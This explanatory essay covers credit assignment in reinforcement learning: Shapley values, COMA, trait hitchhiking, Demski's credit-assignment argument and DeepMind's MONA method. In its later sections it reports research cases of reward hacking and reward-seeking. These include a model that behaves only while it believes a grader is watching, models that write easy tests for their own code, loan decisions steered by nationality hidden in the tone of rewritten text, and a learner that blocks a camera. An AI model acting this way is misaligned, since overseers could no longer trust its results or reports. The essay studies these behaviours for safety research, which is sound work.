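Suppose three porters move a piano that two could carry, and the result is 1 if the piano moves and 0 if it doesn't. If a porter's credit is the result with all three minus the result without that porter, each porter gets 1 − 1 = 0 credit, because the other two could still move the piano.

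A credit of zero correctly indicates only that one porter could leave if the others stayed. If each porter's time subtracts 0.2 from the result, sending one home raises the net result from 0.4 to 0.6. But if all three leave because each has zero credit, the piano doesn't get moved.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages a member's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. The second porter to arrive always adds the full result, and each porter is second in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. These shares add up to the full result, which makes them a sensible way to divide pay. They are a worse guide to who should turn up, because a porter who compares 1/3 with a cost of 0.2 will stay, and the team will keep one more person than it needs.

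Shapley values also require the result for every possible combination of members, which means 8 combinations for three porters and more than a million for a team of 20. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) kept the number manageable by dividing a language-model search agent into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. Either the trained model or its version from before reinforcement learning could fill each role, which gave 16 combinations to run. Training had improved accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, and query writing never accounted for more than 15 percent of the gain. In larger models, credit shifted from reasoning toward extracting the answer. In smaller base models, the gain depended on reasoning and search decisions improving together.

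COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, avoids running the alternatives. It trains a network to estimate Q, the return to expect from everyone's actions together. For each member, it keeps the other members' actions fixed and computes

advantage = Q(actions taken) − average Q over the member's possible actions

The member's own policy sets the weights in the average. Suppose a porter lifts half the time and has just lifted. If both of the others are lifting, the advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. If only one is lifting, the advantage is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Q is only an estimate, though, and it may be wrong for combinations the team has rarely tried. Another family of methods, *value decomposition*, learns a separate value for each member and combines these into the team's value, in the simplest version by adding them.

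### Which traits does a reward strengthen?

In one well-known experiment, a program got a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. It learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits earned the same reward in training, so no comparison of training results could distinguish them. Backpropagation can compute the exact gradient for every connection without showing which habit the network will learn.

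A reward can also strengthen a trait that it doesn't check for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an observer can judge from the model's answers alone, it is

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an answer shows, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov, the covariance, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers begin by restating the question. Of these, 80 percent are correct, against 40 percent of the others. If one step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.04 and of every wrong one by 0.94, the share of answers that restate the question rises from 50 to 51 percent. Like the useless rule that survives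 in a good rule set, restating becomes more common even though the reward did not depend on it and it may have done nothing to make the answers correct.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model was right. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the model followed nearly every wrong suggestion when tested. That isn't very surprising, since copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. The equation tracked the change closely, but it is an exact identity, so the test mainly shows that researchers can estimate it from samples. They also need the probabilities after the update, so they can't use the equation to predict which traits will grow.

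The trait that worries safety researchers most is *reward-seeking*, in which a model thinks about what its grader wants and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A model that considers cheating on a programming test but solves the problem properly because it decides the grader would notice is reward-seeking without hacking, and its behavior is fine only until it believes that no grader is watching.

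Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this trait in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses the style its graders preferred in 80 percent of its programs and the second copy uses that same style in 30 percent, the *grader gap* is 50 points. Setting the grader against another authority helps rule out the possibility that the documents only made one style more familiar.

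Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost. As a check, they measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The method seems to detect something real, but the trend comes from one training run.

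*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in another model, Olmo 3, and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. This was a single replication attempt, made during a training course, but it counts against Meinke's view that models now become reward-seeking "pretty convergently".

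Differences in training may explain the conflict. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that one such pressure is task variety, which makes reward-seeking more likely. A model gets better at a task-specific trick only by practicing that task or similar ones, but it can get better at thinking about the grader on every task. With enough different tasks, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

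The toy model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. It also leaves out any drawbacks of reward-seeking. One reader objected that if reward-seeking only works by relying on the skills for each task, training should favor improving those skills directly. Variety in training tasks might explain the difference between o3 and Olmo 3, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't test the prediction. A better test would train copies of one model on different numbers of tasks, with the same total compute, and measure the grader gap in each.

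## Demski's argument that learning to act depends on learning to predict

Abram Demski (2019) argued in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that a learner with only one history to learn from has to learn to predict before it can learn to act. A company, an animal or a robot out in the world is such a learner, whereas a laboratory can train several copies of one model and compare them.

Demski, an AI alignment researcher, defines credit assignment as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements". The learner has a task, a strategy made of interacting pieces, and some feedback about how well it is doing. The definition covers Holland's rules, voters who judge politicians on their records, and courts that decide who was at fault. It is looser than defining credit as a difference between two actions, because a method that gives individual actions the wrong credit still solves Demski's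 problem if the strategy improves.

Demski argues that a learner can use feedback to see how to improve a prediction, but not how to improve an action, so a part of the learner that predicts must guide its actions. He also claims that this part needs protection from the rest of the learner, and that learners built this way always ignore some effects of their actions. Demski labelled the essay "slightly crazy" and described these claims as conjecture.

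### A learner with only one history

Suppose a café raises its prices in March, changes its coffee supplier in April and sees its profits fall in June. The owner can't rerun the spring at the old prices. She can't simulate it exactly either, because her head is a small part of the town and can't hold a model of the whole town. Demski and Scott Garrabrant call a learner like this an *embedded agent*, because it is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff.

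The owner is doing *online learning*, which means learning while acting in one continuing stream of experience. An offline learner can run a whole strategy, score it and try another. Most reinforcement learning can do something similar because it divides experience into episodes, but the café's results in June depend on what happened in March, and its customers carry over some memories from month to month. Demski argues that even an animal's lifetime isn't an episode for evolution, because counting its offspring would leave out the benefits of parenting and grandparenting, which appear in later generations.

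The owner does have some understanding of her business. If the cost of each cup hasn't changed but fewer people are coming in, the supplier's prices aren't the problem. If the street outside was closed for most of June, she may be right to ignore the fall in profits. In Demski's example, a company deciding whom to fire also relies on knowing how products, sales and costs are related.

### What feedback tells a predictor

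Suppose the owner forecasts 200 customers for Saturday and 150 come. She knows a lower forecast would have been better without having to try one. She also charged $4 a cup that day and made $600. The $600 doesn't show whether charging $5 would have earned more, and some of it may be due to decisions she made months ago. Demski calls this difference between feedback on predictions and feedback on actions the *gradient gap*.

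Zhang's proof about hidden coin flips makes part of this claim precise. The same records fit two possible worlds:

| Coin | Action taken | Reward | Other action in world 1 | Other action in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | 1 | B would earn 0 | B would earn 1 |
| Tails | B | 1 | A would earn 1 | A would earn 0 |

A's credit against B is +½ in world 1 and −½ in world 2, but the two worlds differ only in things that never happen. Even if the learner could see the coin, it couldn't tell the worlds apart, because it never tries B on heads or A on tails.

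But the proof depends on the same coin affecting both the action and what each action would earn. If the learner picked its actions by flipping a separate coin, B would fail half the time in world 1 and never in world 2, so the sign of the credit would soon be clear. A learner can therefore find out what its alternatives are worth without a model, as long as it experiments and similar situations recur. The café owner could roll a die to set each morning's price. This would work fairly well for learning how price affects the day's takings, but much less well for learning how it affects customers who decide over several months whether to keep coming.

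### Where the gradient for actions comes from

Demski concludes that a learner has to get the gradient for its actions from something that already has one. *Actor-critic* methods do this explicitly. The critic is a value function, which learns from its prediction errors, and the actor is a policy, which learns from the critic. If the critic's estimate of the café's future profits rises from $10,000 to $10,400 after a change in the menu, the actor becomes more likely to make such changes. Researchers call these methods *model-free* because they don't predict what the world will do next, but Demski points out that the critic still predicts the return.

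He finds hidden models in other model-free methods too. A learner that trains in a simulator uses a model that somebody else built, and one that uses episodes relies on an assumption about which actions go with which rewards. Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Direct Policy Search needs no simulator and tries every possible program as a policy, in longer and longer trials. This works only if the world keeps returning to the same states, so that one trial doesn't spoil the next.

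Demski thinks an earlier design by Schmidhuber is better, because the policy itself decides when to evaluate its recent changes. If the average reward since a change is below the lifetime average, the learner undoes the change. But the design fails if we subtract the elapsed time from every reward. Suppose the learner earns 10 a day for ten days and then finds a better policy that earns 15. After subtracting the day number, its average is 4.5 over the first ten days and −0.5 over the next ten, so it undoes the improvement. The subtraction lowers every policy's reward equally, so it doesn't change which one is best. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its world, would learn to expect the decline and allow for it.

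Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that REINFORCE learns without any predictive part. Demski replied that REINFORCE waits for an episode to end and groups all its rewards with all its actions, which he considered a crude, built-in model. Shah then suggested a version without episodes, in which the learner credits each reward to every earlier action, giving older actions less weight. If the weight falls by a tenth at each step, then for a reward at time 32 the learner gives a weight of 0.9 to the action at time 31 and only about 0.12 to the action at time 12, even if the action at time 12 alone caused the reward.

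Demski first saw this as another crude model, in which recent actions matter more, but he changed his mind. A punishment the learner can't avoid will wrongly discourage whatever it did beforehand, but in the long run those actions will get undeserved rewards too, so the errors should cancel. The shrinking weight can then represent how much the learner cares about later rewards, rather than a belief about what causes them. Demski called the method a "plausible counterexample", but suspected it needs an *ergodic* environment, one that keeps returning to similar situations whatever the learner did earlier.

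Shah doubted that anyone could prove anything interesting about such a method, but Jonathan Baxter and Peter Bartlett had analyzed a very similar one in 2001. They proved that their method can approximate the gradient of the long-run average reward from one unbroken stream of experience, without a value function. Their proof supports Shah's objection, but it also supports Demski's suspicion, because it assumes that the process settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts.

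Much of life doesn't meet that condition. A café that goes bankrupt can't go back and try a different price. Demski allows that the physical world may be ergodic in principle, but thinks learning would take until the heat death of the universe. A learner that also predicts still needs assumptions. AIXI requires a computable model that fits its world, and Demski admits that the policies it learns have little to recommend them except that they are optimal according to its own beliefs.

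Shah suggested that Demski's real claim was that a predictive part makes learning more efficient, not that learning is impossible without one. Demski replied that he had meant something stronger, but on reflection he thought Shah was right. This is a large concession, since the rest of the argument starts from the need for a predictive part. When readers later nominated *The Credit Assignment Problem* for a book, Demski wrote that he would want to revise it significantly. He had hurried through the introduction to reach the gradient gap, and thought a better version would have covered credit assignment algorithms in more depth.

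Demski himself raised evolution as an exception. It improves organisms without predicting anything, because each genome's reproductive success already provides the necessary feedback. Shah asked why a learner with a good reward function couldn't do the same. Demski replied that evolution tries many genomes in each generation and gets a separate result for each, whereas an acting learner gets a result only for the action it took. GRPO comes close to this by having a model answer the same question several times, but a café can't repeat the same Saturday. An animal can't learn this way during its own life either, because natural selection works through the deaths of some animals and the survival of others.

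Another reader proposed rewarding each part of a system by rerunning a decision without it, and connected this with the Shapley value. Demski replied that a learner with only one history needs a model to do the rerun. He also distinguished dividing credit, which backpropagation and Shapley values do, from having any credit to divide.

### Keeping goals away from beliefs

Demski thinks the part of a learner that acts, the actor, must not be able to alter the part that predicts, the critic. Otherwise the actor could raise the critic's predictions without acting any better. In the same way, a café manager whose bonus depends on profits he forecasts himself can raise his bonus without selling any more coffee. Minsky had worried about something similar in a device that learned from its own rewards.

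Demski dislikes this conclusion for two reasons. The first is practical, since a learner should use its limited computing power to predict things that matter, but the part that acts decides what matters. The second is that an agent with one goal seems to have acquired another. It tries to maximize utility when it acts and accuracy when it forms beliefs, which Demski describes as "two different consequentialist agents". If such an agent could redesign itself, it might remove the barrier that had allowed it to become an effective agent.

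One commenter answered that he thinks of his beliefs as he thinks of his pocket calculator, which helps him reach his goals without needing to share them. He argued that an agent that cares about the real world has good reason to keep its beliefs accurate, so it wouldn't want to remove the barrier. He thought the danger came in the middle of training, when a learner is clever enough to corrupt its beliefs but doesn't yet understand why it shouldn't. Demski basically agreed. He also accepted another reader's point that a predictor just follows an update rule and doesn't plan how to become more accurate, so calling it a second agent was an exaggeration. He still held that the acting part must not be free to manipulate the predictor.

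The calculator commenter also suggested how brains might let goals guide beliefs without taking them over. Goals influence where an animal looks, how strongly it learns from an error and which memories it replays. If the café owner cares more about Saturdays than Mondays, she might correct her Saturday forecast by half of each error and her Monday forecast by a hundredth. Both forecasts still move toward what happened. This protects beliefs only partly, because an owner who never reads customers' complaints can keep a false belief without making a biased update. Demski suspected that humans rely on a messy arrangement like this, in which goals distort beliefs but only within limits.

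Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, rejects the separation between beliefs and goals. In her theory, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. Which case is worst depends on what the agent wants, so its rule for updating beliefs depends on its utility function and in some sense even on its policy. This shows that a coherent theory of learning doesn't have to keep beliefs and goals separate. But Kosoy's comments give definitions rather than a practical training method, so they don't settle whether a real learner could do without the separation.

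Another reply drew on *predictive processing*, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, a person lifts a cup by predicting the sensation of a raised arm, and the muscles then make the prediction come true. If perception and action use the same machinery, the gradient gap might disappear. Demski considered the theory relevant but thought it obscured the problem more than it solved it. His doubt seems reasonable, because when the arm is still on the table, the brain can remove the error either by lifting the arm or by dropping the prediction. Something has to determine which predictions the brain keeps, and learning that from experience looks much like the original problem of learning what to do.

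### Partial agency and myopia

The essay belongs to Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), a sequence of six posts on systems that optimize some consequences of their outputs while ignoring others. For example, a forecaster's warnings about a bank can cause customers to withdraw their money. A fully agentic forecaster optimizing only for accuracy might predict a collapse to bring one about. A partial agent would fit its forecasts to the world without trying to make them come true. *Myopia* means ignoring some of one's effects, such as those beyond the current episode.

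The gradient that a predictor gets directly from the outcome is already myopic in this sense. It treats the outcome as fixed and moves the forecast toward it, even if the forecast helped cause that outcome. Demski conjectures that all models introduce some form of myopia. If he is right, and acting also requires a model, then no learning method rewards full agency.

Demski's example is an agent based on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been proved or disproved. Suppose a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box holding $1,000. The agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what it predicted. The prediction then looks like a settled fact, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor foresees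 this from the agent's general way of reasoning and leaves the closed box empty. The agent has ignored how its way of choosing affects the prediction. Demski notes that a patch can fix this case, but that any particular version of the patch fails on new problems.

Demski wrote that he didn't believe the whole argument "with high probability". His concession to Shah weakens it, although he pointed out that ordinary REINFORCE is myopic because it ignores rewards beyond the episode. Shah's version gives little weight to distant rewards, which could also be called myopic. But defining myopia more broadly makes it less surprising that every learner is myopic in some way. Demski added one more post to the sequence in February 2020, and his later comment on the essay addressed its presentation but not whether the conjecture had held up.

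### MONA, or shortening credit on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, treat myopia as a safety measure. Their team at Google DeepMind, with Shah as senior author, wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, which is reward hacking that takes several steps working together. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In place of the return, MONA uses

training signal = immediate reward + approval

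where approval is an overseer's judgment, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The learner can still acquire far-sighted behavior, but the foresight comes from the overseer. This resembles Demski's two-part learner, with the overseer doing the predicting.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, and its second on how many of them the code passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the second reward also gave credit to the tests, so the model learned to write easy ones. It scored well in training but poorly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, the training score was lower but the code was better, although both methods used the same rewards.

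In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 percent of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning encoded the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality changed its decisions. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

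In the third experiment, a learner on a small grid was meant to push one box into a hole, but it could block a camera and collect the reward for two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results from the original team's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the learner cheated in 0 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

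These results depend on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the loan model actually made, the hidden nationality signals came back. The learner no longer got credit for its own later decisions, but it could still raise its approval by sending signals to the copy. To prevent this, approval has to be based on the effects the overseer expects an action to have rather than its actual effects.

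MONA also has drawbacks. It can't stop cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers, and it leaves the learner with a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. It would probably also miss plans that are good for reasons the overseer can't see, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. The team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Myopic training also doesn't guarantee myopic behavior. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time but write coherent paragraphs. Even if Demski is right that no learning method rewards full agency, a trained system might pursue distant effects that its training never rewarded.

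Heath replaced the perfect approval signal in the grid experiment with one learned from examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low score may mostly reflect too little training. A learner that seldom finishes the task also has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.
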